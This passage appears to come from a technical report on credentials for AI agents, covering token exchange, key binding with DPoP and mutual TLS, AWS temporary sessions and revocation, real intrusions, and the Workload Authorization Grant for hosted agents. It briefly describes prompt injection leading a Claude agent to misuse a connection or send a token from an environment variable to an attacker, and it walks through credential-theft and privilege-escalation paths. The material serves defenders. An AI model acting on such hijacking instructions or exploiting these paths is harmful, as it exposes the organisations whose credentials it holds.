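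In this design, the token lists all of Alice's departments, and the policy engine narrows the agent's access when the document service consults it. An administrator can therefore restrict an agent without waiting for tokens to expire. But a service that read the token and skipped the policy engine could give the agent all of Alice's access.

### The same exchange with a client secret

Carbone's chatbot is the clearest example of an attested actor token. The agent, which shares no secret with Ping Identity's STS, sends its JWT-SVID with the exchange request. The STS checks who signed the token, whether the STS is its intended audience and which workload it names.

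Now suppose an operator wants Red Hat's design, with an actor token of this kind, on a platform where SPIRE is unavailable. The agent authenticates to the STS with a client secret, which is a password for software, and the STS fills in the `act` claim with the name registered for that secret. Red Hat describes static client secrets as the usual arrangement for agents on its own platform today. Repeating each check for the invoice agent gives this result:

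| Check | With an attested actor token | With a client secret |
|---|---|---|
| Is the clerk's token genuine and unexpired? | The STS verifies it | Unchanged |
| Which program is asking? | SPIRE inspected the process before issuing the JWT-SVID | Any program with the secret passes |
| May this agent act for this clerk? | The STS applies its rule to an attested name | The STS applies the same rule to a name that rests on the secret |
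| Which permissions result? | The intersection | The same calculation, but the agent's part rests on the secret |
| Is the new token genuine, unexpired and meant for this service? | The storage service verifies it | Unchanged |
| Who acted, according to the log? | The attested workload | Whoever had the secret, under the agent's name |
| Which service opened the connection? | Its SVID identifies it | Without SVIDs, the storage service has only the token |

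The checks on the clerk and on the new token are unaffected. The checks on the agent still run, but if somebody has copied the secret, a different program can pass them. Red Hat's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Zero Trust Demo*, the repository for the demonstration, includes a mode that runs without SPIRE and uses made-up identities. This mode is useful for teaching, and the permission rules work the same way even though nobody has verified the names.

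However, a thief who finds the secret in a configuration file cannot open the invoice folder without also having a clerk's token to send as the subject token, because Red Hat's policy denies any agent request not made on behalf of a user. This is an advantage over an API key, but it is lost if the STS also lets the agent request tokens in its own name, which Red Hat describes as common, or if the thief can read the agent's memory, which receives clerks' tokens throughout the day.

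A client secret is still much better than no client authentication. Jones and colleagues warn that without client authentication, anyone who steals a user's token can trade it at the STS for others. A thief could copy either a client secret or a JWT-SVID, but the secret works until someone changes it, while the JWT-SVID expires within minutes and cannot be used to get the next one.

A SPIFFE name in a token does not show how the STS authenticated the workload. Red Hat lists SVID certificates among AuthBridge's building blocks for authenticating to Keycloak, but the documentation for Kagenti's *AuthBridge* describes a weaker method, a client secret. Kagenti registers each workload in Keycloak under its SPIFFE ID, generates the secret and puts it in a file that the proxy can read. AuthBridge then authenticates with that secret to exchange tokens. Alauda's *AuthBridge on the Tool with Token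 Exchange*, a vendor guide to the same software, includes a step to wait for the secret to appear. Kagenti counts this as "no static secrets" because its software generates the credentials automatically. That keeps passwords out of source code, but anyone who copies the file can still authenticate to Keycloak under the workload's SPIFFE name.

Keycloak clients can now avoid the stored secret by sending a signed token from another trusted issuer, as Keycloak's *Federated client authentication* (2026) explains. Slides from KubeCon, the CNCF's conference, list SPIFFE and Kubernetes among the supported issuers. The token should name only Keycloak as its audience, since any other service that received it could otherwise use it to authenticate as the client.

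Some products also support an older OAuth request type that doesn't include an actor token field. agentgateway (2026), a gateway for agent traffic, rejects actor tokens in these requests, and its sample configuration identifies the caller with a client secret.

### Binding a token to a key with DPoP

Attesting the agent does not protect the new token after the STS has issued it. Carbone acknowledges that the tokens in the chatbot demonstration are still bearer tokens, the kind that thieves used in the Salesloft Drift case of 2025. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to make such tokens sender-constrained. Their standard, RFC 9449, works as follows for the invoice agent:

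1. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. It adds a DPoP proof to its exchange request. This is a small JWT containing the public key, the request's method and address, the time and a unique ID, and the agent signs it with the private key.
3. The STS verifies the signature and puts a hash of the public key in the new token. The response gives the token type as `DPoP` instead of `Bearer`.
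4. For every request to the storage service, the agent signs a new proof, which also contains a hash of the token.
5. The storage service verifies the signature, compares the public key with the hash in the token, and checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this request and this token.

The token gains one claim, `cnf` (confirmation):

```
"cnf": {
  "jkt": "<hash of the agent's public key>"
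}
```

The proof for reading the invoice folder has this content, with the public key in its header:

```
{
  "jti": "<unique ID>",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "<address of the invoice folder>",
  "iat": 1796465760,
  "ath": "<hash of the token>"
}
```

A thief who copies the token from a log cannot sign the proof needed to use it on another computer. Copying a proof as well helps only briefly, because services should accept each proof for only seconds or minutes. Each proof also covers only one method and one address, and a service that records the proofs' unique IDs can reject a second use.

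The proof does not cover the body of a request. An attacker who controls a proxy that decrypts traffic to the payment system could change the amount of a proposed payment, and the proof would still be valid. Hostile code inside the agent can also sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them from another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. Such proofs stop working when the token expires, because each contains a hash of that token. A service can block proofs signed in advance entirely by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

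The relying service must also support DPoP. Otherwise, it will probably ignore the `cnf` claim and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

### Binding a token with mutual TLS

In an ordinary secure web connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the client presents one too, and proves during the opening handshake that it holds the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, use this in two independent ways. The STS can authenticate the agent by its certificate, which removes the need for a client secret. It can also bind the new token to the certificate by including the certificate's hash:

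```
"cnf": {
  "x5t#S256": "<hash of the agent's certificate>"
}
```

The agent must then use the same certificate when it connects to the storage service. The service hashes the certificate from the connection and rejects the request if the result differs from the hash in the token. Unlike with DPoP, the agent does not have to sign each request separately.

This suits a workload that already has an SVID certificate. But each time SPIRE renews the certificate, tokens bound to the old one stop working and the agent has to request new ones. Proxies cause more trouble, because many companies have a load balancer or gateway that ends the TLS connection and opens another to the service behind it, so the service never sees the agent's certificate directly. Kasselman and colleagues consider proofs inside the message more robust in such systems, but note that an attacker may be able to relay these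 proofs because they have no built-in tie to the connection.

In Red Hat's demonstration, mutual TLS stops a thief outside the cluster from using a stolen token, because the thief has no SVID. Red Hat argues that no stolen token can get past it, but a compromised service inside the cluster has an SVID and might be able to use another service's token. To prevent this, Keycloak could bind each token to one certificate, or the document service could restrict which callers it accepts.

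### What possession of a key proves

Both methods show that the caller can use a particular private key, but they don't identify the software making the call. With DPoP, the client generates the key, and the STS accepts any public key that comes with a valid signature. Fett and colleagues state that DPoP is not a client authentication method. Campbell and colleagues allow self-signed certificates, which anyone can make. A relying service that uses certificates only for binding need not check who issued them.

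A thief who has copied both the invoice agent's client secret and a clerk's token can generate a new key pair, sign a DPoP proof with it and send the exchange request. Because the secret is correct and the proof is valid, the STS binds the new token to the thief's key. The thief can then use the token and pass every check at the storage service. The real invoice agent could not use a copy of the token because it doesn't have the thief's key.

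An operator without attestation can prevent this by registering the agent's key in advance. During setup, an administrator records the agent's self-signed certificate with the STS, which then refuses any caller that cannot prove it holds the matching private key. If that key is in a security chip, the evidence identifies a machine, which is a large improvement on a password. But a malicious package running under account 1200 may still be able to use the chip to sign requests. Fett and colleagues concede that an attacker who runs code inside the client can send valid requests while the client is online, even when nobody can export the key.

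An SVID's key is better evidence than a registered key because SPIRE inspects the workload before issuing the SVID. An STS that accepts both should record in each token which kind of key it checked, because the `cnf` claim looks the same in both cases.

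## AWS Security Token Service: temporary keys for a single task

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, runs its own STS, probably the best-known one. It issues temporary keys for AWS services and uses Amazon's own protocol instead of OAuth token exchange. Suppose the accounts department keeps its invoices on AWS, and a credential broker calls the STS on the invoice agent's behalf.

The main operation is AssumeRole. A role is a named set of permissions that callers take on temporarily. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, an administrator gives each role a trust policy, which names who may assume it, and a permissions policy, which lists what they may then do. A caller who assumes the role gets a session with a fixed lifetime.

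### Requesting a session

When the clerk asks the invoice agent to process the morning's bills, the broker sends the STS this request, shown here without its signature or web encoding:

```
Action=AssumeRole
&RoleArn=arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/finance-files
&RoleSessionName=invoice-agent-17
&DurationSeconds=900
&SourceIdentity=clerk@example.com
&Tags.member.1.Key=Task
&Tags.member.1.Value=morning-bills
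&TransitiveTagKeys.member.1=Task
&Policy=<the session policy>
```

`RoleArn` is the role's full name. STS verifies the broker's signature and checks that the role's trust policy lets the broker assume the role. It then returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, and the broker passes all three to the agent.

The agent signs each request to AWS with the secret key and sends the session token with it, but doesn't send the secret key. This is safer than a bearer token because someone who copies a request from a log can't sign new ones. But a thief who copies the access key ID, secret key and session token from the agent's memory or a file can use them from any computer.

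The STS has authenticated only the broker, so the session is the same whether or not the broker attested the agent.

A trust policy can require more than the caller's identity. If the broker belongs to another company, the role usually trusts everyone in that company's AWS account, so the administrator can also require the caller to include an external ID, a string the two companies have agreed on. This narrows the set of callers, but it is weak evidence about which software is calling. A trust policy can also require a code from a person's authentication device, but an agent working overnight has nobody to provide one.

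### The role, the session policy and their intersection

The company keeps its financial files in one bucket, a storage area in Amazon's S3 service. The auditors' software uses the same role as the invoice agent, so the role's permissions cover the whole bucket:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-finance/*"
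  }]
}
```

`s3:GetObject` is permission to read a file. The broker narrows the role for this task by attaching a session policy. Suppose its developer also allowed deletion, expecting the agent to tidy up after itself:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-finance/invoices/*"
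  }]
}
```

AWS allows only the intersection of the two policies, which here is one action on one folder:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-finance/invoices/*"
}
```

One of these three requests from the agent succeeds, assuming that the bucket has no policy of its own that grants more access:

| Request | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Result |
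|---|---|---|---|
| Read `invoices/0417.pdf` | yes | yes | succeeds |
| Read `archive/0032.pdf` | yes | no | fails |
| Delete `invoices/0417.pdf` | no | yes | fails |

A session policy can never grant permissions that the role lacks, even if a developer lists them by mistake. AWS is stricter in this respect than the OAuth token exchange standard.

However, the session policy is optional. If the trust policy let the invoice agent call AssumeRole itself, a hijacked agent could leave out the session policy and read the archive too. The trust policy should therefore name only the broker.

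Session policies also have a size limit of 2,048 characters. With file names like these, a policy that listed invoices one by one would reach the limit after about 35. To set finer limits, a broker can put each task's files in a separate folder and name only that folder in the policy.

### Lifetimes

An AssumeRole session lasts one hour by default and 15 minutes at minimum. The administrator sets the maximum for each role, from one hour to 12 hours. If a caller asks for longer, STS rejects the request instead of shortening the session. Because the maximum can't be set below an hour, the administrator can't use it to enforce 15-minute sessions, so the broker has to request them.

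Using one role's session to assume another role, known as role chaining, limits the new session to one hour, even if the second role allows longer sessions. A broker that runs under a role will normally face this limit. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, the limit does not apply to applications that get their permissions from a role on an Amazon EC2 virtual machine.

AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a longer range, up to 36 hours with a default of 12, because it also covers the STS operations GetSessionToken and GetFederationToken. A thief can't use the invoice agent's session to get credentials with those longer lifetimes, because credentials from AssumeRole don't work for either operation.

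### Session names, tags and source identity in the logs

CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records requests under the name of the session that made them. For the invoice agent that name is:

```
arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/finance-files/invoice-agent-17
```

An investigator can see from the source identity, `clerk@example.com`, whose task the agent was doing. The source identity stays attached if the session assumes another role. Session tags can hold other details, such as the task, but they pass to the next role only if the caller marked them as transitive. A later caller who tries to reset an inherited tag gets an error.

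Tags can also affect access, because an administrator can write policies that depend on them. A session tag overrides a role tag with the same key, so a caller who is allowed to set any tag might gain permissions. AWS lets the administrator restrict which tags a caller can pass.

The caller chooses all these values unless a policy restricts them. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who broke into a company's AWS account in November 2025 and named sessions "explore", "pwned" and "claude-session". An honest broker can provide much more reliable names, but only if it verifies them first.

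### Revoking a session

Temporary keys remain valid until they expire, but AWS evaluates their permissions at every request, so an administrator can make them useless by changing what the role permits. Amazon's documentation seems to contradict itself on whether anyone can revoke a session. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that issued credentials "cannot be revoked", while the page on disabling permissions says they can be, but both describe this same mechanism.

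AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes the standard way to do this, which attaches a policy named `AWSRevokeOlderSessions` to the role. A policy of this kind looks like this:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T10:06:00Z"
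      }
    }
  }]
}
```

It blocks every session of the role that began before 10:06, including those of the auditors' software. Later sessions are unaffected, so legitimate programs can recover by requesting new ones. The administrator can also deny particular sessions without affecting the role's other sessions, for example by blocking one source identity. This works only if the broker gave its sessions distinct values for the attribute being blocked.

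Deleting the broker's own credential does not end the sessions it has already obtained, because the sessions' permissions come from the role. Suppose a thief steals the broker's long-term access key and uses it at 10:00 to open a 12-hour session, which the role's settings allow. At 10:05 the administrator discovers the theft and deletes the key. The thief can't open more sessions, but the existing one works until 22:00.

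Revoking the sessions without deleting the key fails too. The thief can use the key to open a new session, which is too recent for the policy to block. The policy also doesn't affect requests signed with long-term keys, because those requests have no token issue time. The administrator should delete the key first and then revoke every session that began before the deletion.

### How much time a thief gets

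A thief can use a stolen token until it expires. A 15-minute token stolen five minutes after issue works for another ten minutes. If theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token, half an hour for a one-hour token and six hours for a 12-hour token.

Whether that is enough depends on how quickly thieves work, which several groups have recently measured with decoys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers that gave temporary AWS credentials to anyone who requested certain configuration files. On August 29, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets. Ten seconds later, it was using them to call a language model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. A machine in Brussels was just as quick on September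 3.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports a similar experiment over five days in May, using AWS access keys on a server that appeared to run AI software. In six cases, thieves first used the keys 30 to 105 seconds after stealing them. In a seventh, this took 37 minutes, perhaps because the thief's software processed stolen keys in batches.

Thieves take a little longer to try keys leaked in public places because they first have to find them. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that the security company Entro posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes in the fastest case.

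Some thieves take much longer to exploit stolen credentials. In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP planted credential-stealing malware in Trivy, a security scanner. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* found that somebody tested stolen credentials within hours, but did not start exploring victims' AWS accounts until at least about 24 hours after the theft.

If the thief waits for a time *d* before first using the token, the chance that it has already expired is *d*/*L*, or 100% once *d* reaches *L*. This again assumes that theft is equally likely at any moment.

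| Delay before first use | 15-minute token expired | One-hour token expired | 12-hour token expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (hrbrmstr) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 105 seconds (CyberDesserts, slowest of the six quick cases) | 12% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 17 minutes (Cabra, average) | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| 37 minutes (CyberDesserts, slowest case) | 100% | 62% | 5% |
| 24 hours (Wiz, start of exploration) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

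Even the shortest lifetime that AWS offers gives little protection against an automated attacker. These measurements mostly come from keys left where scanners would find them. Someone who steals a token from an agent's memory may work at a different pace, though there is no obvious reason to expect them to be slow.

An attack also continues after the first use of a stolen credential. In the intrusion that Brucato and Clark studied, the thief needed eight minutes to get from a stolen key to administrator access. If a token were stolen at a random moment in its lifetime, the chance that it would expire within eight minutes is 53% for a 15-minute token, 13% for a one-hour token, and 1% for a 12-hour token.

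According to CyberDesserts, CloudTrail typically delivers its records five to 15 minutes after a request, so a 15-minute token may well expire before a defender sees its misuse. Revocation is more useful for longer sessions.

Expiry works best against people who stockpile credentials. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes GitHub tokens stolen in May and reused weeks later, apparently by different groups. Long-lived AWS keys can stay useful for much longer. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 leaked key pairs and found that 9,308 still worked. Truffle Security (2026) adds that the typical key gives access to an abandoned experiment, though some give access to production systems. Even a 12-hour lifetime would have made nearly all of these keys useless.

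When a thief acts quickly, a key's permissions matter more than its short lifetime. The credentials in hrbrmstr's experiment were genuine, but their role had a policy denying everything, so all attempts to use a model failed. Bedrock would also refuse model requests from a thief with the invoice agent's session, but the thief could still read the invoices.

### Renewal by a compromised agent

The calculation above applies to a thief who has only the token. An attacker who controls the invoice agent, or has copied its initial credential, can keep requesting new sessions. If the operator cuts the agent off *D* after the compromise, the attacker may have requested a session just before, so access can last for *D* + *L*.

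If the operator takes three days to notice, the attacker has up to 72 hours and 15 minutes with 15-minute sessions, 73 hours with one-hour sessions and 84 hours with 12-hour sessions. Making sessions 48 times shorter reduces the total exposure by only 14%, far less than noticing on the first day would.

A thief may also be able to renew a session without the broker. If a role's policies let its own sessions assume it again, the thief can start a new one-hour session before the old one ends, and repeat this indefinitely.

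A thief can also use one credential to create others. The intruder Brucato and Clark describe started with the access keys of a user who could edit the code of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. One function had administrator permissions. The intruder rewrote it to create new access keys for an administrator, and eventually used 19 identities in the account. Even if the first credential had been a session that expired after 15 minutes, any keys created in the meantime would have kept working. An agent's session should therefore never have permission to create users, keys or roles, or to change programs that have more permissions than the agent does.

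### Trusting tokens from outside AWS

AssumeRole requires the caller to have AWS credentials already. A workload outside AWS can use a different operation, AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity, and present a signed token from an issuer that the company has registered with AWS. A common issuer is GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for code stored on GitHub. Suppose the company uses it to install new releases of the invoice agent. The role for that job could have this trust policy, where `<issuer>` is the address of GitHub's token service:

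```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:oidc-provider/<issuer>"
    },
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "<issuer>:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
        "<issuer>:sub": "repo:example/invoice-agent:ref:refs/heads/main"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

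When the job starts, it requests a token from GitHub, which signs one that names the job's repository and branch. The job sends this token to the STS, which verifies it and checks the policy's two conditions. The token must be addressed to the STS, and it must come from a job on the main branch of the `invoice-agent` repository. If both conditions are met, the STS gives the job a temporary session.

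GitHub's token is a platform assertion, and it removes the need to store an AWS key on GitHub. But anyone who can run a job on that branch can get the session. If the administrator loosened the `sub` condition to match `repo:example/*`, a job in any of the company's repositories could get it too.

No broker takes part in this exchange. The job can attach a session policy to its own request, but an attacker who controls the job will leave it out, so only the role's permissions will limit what the temporary keys can do.

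### The UNC6426 intrusion

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how an attacker abused this kind of trust. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the case in 2025 for an unnamed client. Google attributes the intrusion to UNC6426, its label for an attacker it has not identified.

The attack began on August 24, 2025, when an unknown group put malicious code into Nx, a popular package for building JavaScript software. An employee of the victim company opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, which updated itself and ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub access token and uploaded it to a public repository. It also tried to use the AI tool on the employee's computer to search for configuration files.

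Two days after the first compromise, UNC6426 explored the company's GitHub account with Nord Stream, a tool that extracts secrets by running malicious jobs. The tool extracted the credentials of a GitHub service account. A day later, the attacker used that account and the same tool to obtain temporary AWS credentials for a role named `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`.

The role's permissions were too broad. CloudFormation is Amazon's service for setting up infrastructure from a template, and the attacker submitted a template that only created a new role with full administrator permissions. According to Google, the attacker went from a stolen GitHub token to AWS administrator in under 72 hours. The attacker then read files in S3, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code repositories public. The company noticed three days after the first compromise and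 quickly removed the attacker's access.

As far as Google's description shows, the STS worked as configured. The attacker did not need to forge a token, because the company's GitHub account could run jobs that the AWS role trusted. Short session lifetimes did not help, because the attacker could run another job to get a new session and soon had an administrator role.

Google doesn't give the trust policy's conditions, so it is unclear whether stricter ones would have stopped the attack. They would have made no difference if the stolen service account could run jobs on the trusted branch. Google mainly criticizes the role's permissions. It recommends letting such a role update existing sets of infrastructure but not create new ones, and requiring a second approval before anyone creates a role. The approval requirement is probably more important, because an update to an existing template can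 also add an administrator role if the permissions allow it.

### AWS features for agents

Since June 2026, a company's own application can look up which AWS accounts and roles a signed-in user has and fetch temporary credentials for them (AWS, 2026). A broker could use this to act for the clerk without having a powerful role of its own. But the credentials would be for a role chosen to suit the clerk, which may permit far more than reading one folder of invoices.

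KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed separate identities for agents at its annual conference in December 2026. In the example above, the invoice agent and the auditors' software share a role, and only the session name chosen by the broker distinguishes them in the log. Giving the agent its own identity should make it easier to set its permissions and trace its requests.

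AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* describes AgentCore Identity, an existing AWS service that gives agents access to both AWS and outside services. An administrator can limit which agent identities may fetch which credentials. If the agent runs on Amazon's agent platform, AWS creates its identity automatically. If it runs elsewhere, someone in the company has to register it by hand, and the agent still needs an initial credential.

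## Hosted agents: the platform vouches for the workload

Suppose the accounts department stops running the invoice agent itself and rents it from a company that hosts agents. The payment system is an online service from another vendor. That vendor can't inspect the agent's process, but it can accept a platform assertion signed by the hosting company, much as AWS accepts signed tokens from GitHub Actions.

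Many hosted agents share one long-lived key instead. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, says this happens because employees set up an agent for each chat channel, repository or pipeline but usually lack the authority to create credentials at the services it will use. They use a key that an administrator created earlier, so the services can't tell the agents apart. A December announcement, Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), adds that cutting off one agent then means replacing the key for all of them.

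### The Workload Authorization Grant

The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) is a proposal to give each hosted agent its own access tokens without a stored key. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, published the first version on August 3, 2026, building on the framework of Kasselman and colleagues. Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026) published the current version on November 2. Its five authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity.

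WAG is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the IETF. No working group has adopted it, and it expires on May 6, 2027. The draft describes itself as early and exploratory and says it "does not describe a shipped or committed design". On December 8, 2026, five weeks after the draft was posted, Anthropic announced support for WAG and called it an open standard. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a public beta in Claude Tag, which lets teams use Anthropic's Claude models in Slack channels, and a private beta in Claude Managed Agents. The monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company PostHog accept WAG in their MCP servers, and CVS Health uses it to connect agents to its internal MCP servers.

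For the invoice agent, the August version would work as follows:

1. An administrator tells the payment vendor's authorization server, which acts as the STS here, to trust the platform's issuer for this company. The server can then fetch the issuer's public keys, so nobody has to hand over a secret.
2. An employee creates the invoice agent on the platform, which gives it a permanent identifier. Nobody has to register the agent with the payment vendor.
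3. When the agent needs the payment system, the platform signs a short-lived JWT that names the agent and the authorization server.
4. The agent presents the JWT at the server's token endpoint, the address where it issues tokens.
5. The server verifies the signature, audience and expiry, applies its own policy and returns an access token. It can't reject the agent merely for being new.
6. The agent uses the access token at the payment system, which needs no changes.

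The request in step 4 looks like this, without web encoding:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.payments.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
&assertion=<the signed JWT>
&resource=<address of the payment system>
```

The JWT has these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "example-co.platform.example",
  "sub": "wimse://example-co.platform.example/agent/4c81e0b7",
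  "aud": ["auth.payments.example",
          "auth.payments.example/token"],
  "iat": 1796465700,
  "exp": 1796466000,
  "jti": "<unique ID>",
  "name": "Invoice agent",
  "namespace": "example-co/accounts",
  "groups": ["accounts"],
  "roles": ["proposer"],
  "ctx": "channel:morning-bills"
}
```

The request contains no client secret, because the server relies on the platform's signature. The agent's identifier is deliberately opaque, and the platform must never reassign it. If the payment vendor recognised agents by name, someone could delete the invoice agent and give its name to a new agent, which would inherit the old agent's access.

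The server is not allowed to issue refresh tokens, so the platform can retire an agent by no longer signing JWTs for it. With the five-minute JWT above and a 15-minute access token, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 20 minutes.

### Who chooses the permissions

The payment vendor's server decides what the agent may do. The JWT doesn't request any permissions, and membership of the `accounts` group grants nothing until an administrator writes a rule, such as one that lets agents in `accounts` propose payments.

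But the platform decides which agents belong to `accounts`, so such a rule gives it part of the decision. The administrator could instead name the invoice agent's identifier in the rule, which is safer but brings back the separate setup for each agent that WAG was designed to avoid.

WAG also covers only agents acting on their own behalf, leaving other protocols to add the user, with the agent as the actor. Until they do, the server can't limit the agent to what the clerk may do. A trainee who isn't allowed to propose payments could ask the agent to propose one, and the payment system would receive an ordinary request from the agent.

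Curity, which sells identity software, raised a related objection to an earlier access model for Claude Tag. Its *AI Agent Access Control* warns of "moving too much authorization logic into an AI workspace". WAG partly addresses this objection because the authorization server sets the permissions. But an administrator still chooses in Claude's settings which channels can use a connection, and Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* favours giving Claude generous access from the start.

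### The beta in Claude Tag

In Claude Tag, an agent is Claude's identity in one Slack channel. When Claude calls a connected service, a component called Agent Proxy obtains a signed identity token and exchanges it for an access token, which it attaches to the request. Anthropic's *Connect an authorization server* explains that this happens outside the sandbox where Claude works, so Claude sees neither token. A prompt injection therefore can't make Claude reveal them, although it may still make Claude misuse the connection.

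This protection depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Limits for federated cloud access* restricts these connections to environments that Anthropic hosts. When its coding agent runs on a customer's machines, Anthropic puts a signed token in an environment variable, where scripts that Claude runs can use it, so a hijacked session could send the token to an attacker.

The beta differs from the August version of the draft in several ways, as Anthropic's *Identity token reference* shows:

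| | August draft | Claude Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A separate one for each customer | One for all customers |
| Claims for setting permissions | Groups, roles, namespace and context | Organisation, agent, and Slack workspace and channel |
| Rules based on the identifier | Exact match only | Exact match preferred, but a shared prefix is allowed |
| Lifetime of the signed JWT | As short as practical; five minutes in the example | 10 minutes |

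Without groups or roles, an administrator who wants different permissions for different agents has to identify each one. The console doesn't show the agents' IDs, so the administrator must find them in tokens or logs. If someone deletes a Slack channel and recreates it, the new channel's agent has a new ID and doesn't get any access that depended on the old ID.

Agent Proxy reuses an access token only if its lifetime is between five minutes and one day, so if the payment vendor issued two-minute tokens, every call to the payment system would need a new exchange.

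### Exchanging another platform's token for access to the Claude API

A customer's workload can also use its own platform's token to access Claude. Suppose the accounts department again runs the invoice agent on its own servers, and the agent sends text to the Claude API. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how the agent can do this without an API key.

An administrator first registers the issuer of the company's tokens, such as its SPIRE server. The administrator then creates a service account, which is a named identity for software, and a federation rule that links the issuer to that account. For example, a rule could let an agent act as the service account `invoices` if its token comes from that issuer and has the subject `spiffe://example.org/invoice-agent`.

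The agent sends its token with this request, whose main fields are in Anthropic's *WIF reference*:

```
{
  "grant_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer",
  "assertion": "<the invoice agent's JWT-SVID>",
  "federation_rule_id": "<the rule's ID>",
  "organization_id": "<the company's ID>",
  "service_account_id": "<the ID of invoices>"
}
```

Anthropic verifies the signature, checks the token against the named rule and returns an access token. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* describes a similar service for OpenAI's API that uses the OAuth token exchange request type.

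The access token's lifetime depends on the rule and on how long the original token has left. If *R* is the lifetime in the rule and *J* is the original token's remaining lifetime, both in seconds, the access token lasts

*L* = max(60, min(*R*, 2*J*))

*R* can be anything from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, although the setup wizard fills in 10 minutes. Some examples:

| Lifetime in the rule | Original token has left | Access token lasts |
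|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes (a new JWT-SVID with SPIRE's default lifetime) | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |

The access token in the last row outlives the original by 12 hours, although Anthropic says the doubling rule keeps this margin small. The margin is small when the original is short-lived.

By default, Anthropic accepts an original token with a unique ID only once, so a thief can't reuse one the agent has already exchanged. An administrator can turn this check off for an issuer whose tokens don't change often enough, but that removes the protection from all of the issuer's rules.

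By default, the access token grants the same access as an API key for one workspace, so the main improvement is its shorter lifetime. A company can accidentally lose that benefit by leaving an old API key in the agent's environment variables, because Anthropic's software uses that key instead of the federation settings there.

### What the signature leaves out

A platform may check its workloads thoroughly before signing anything. An IETF working-group draft describes platforms issuing credentials after verifying a workload's environment and attributes, but the method varies by platform. Runtime attestation is outside the scope of WAG's August version, and the example JWT contains no evidence of how the platform identified the agent.

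The payment vendor is therefore doing fallback issuance, even if the platform has just attested the agent. The JWT is still better evidence than a client secret because it works at only one server and soon expires.

The Claude API has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* explains that the API accepts JWT-SVIDs, but a JWT-SVID doesn't show how strictly SPIRE checked the workload. Anthropic warns that federation is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider".

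A platform that hosts both the agent and its model could attest to more than SPIRE can, including which model is running and what system prompt the agent has. However, the claims that Anthropic documents for Claude Tag include neither.

The security section of WAG's August version only lists topics, including stolen JWTs, agents the server has never seen, confusion between customers, and the platform's position as the root of trust. Other parts of the draft address some of these. For example, the server must accept an unknown agent's identity but should give it only the permissions that the administrator's rules allow for an agent with its properties.

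The draft relies on short lifetimes to protect against theft, since the JWT is a bearer token. Carleton considers binding tokens to a key but leaves the question open. In Claude Tag, each exchange with an authorization server uses a new JWT with its own ID, so the server can reject one it has already accepted. A thief would then have to present the stolen JWT before Agent Proxy did.

### A compromised platform

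An attacker who obtains the platform's signing key can impersonate the invoice agent without having access to it. The attacker can also invent an agent, put it in the `accounts` group and request a token. The payment vendor has no list of agents to check against, because WAG is meant to work without one.

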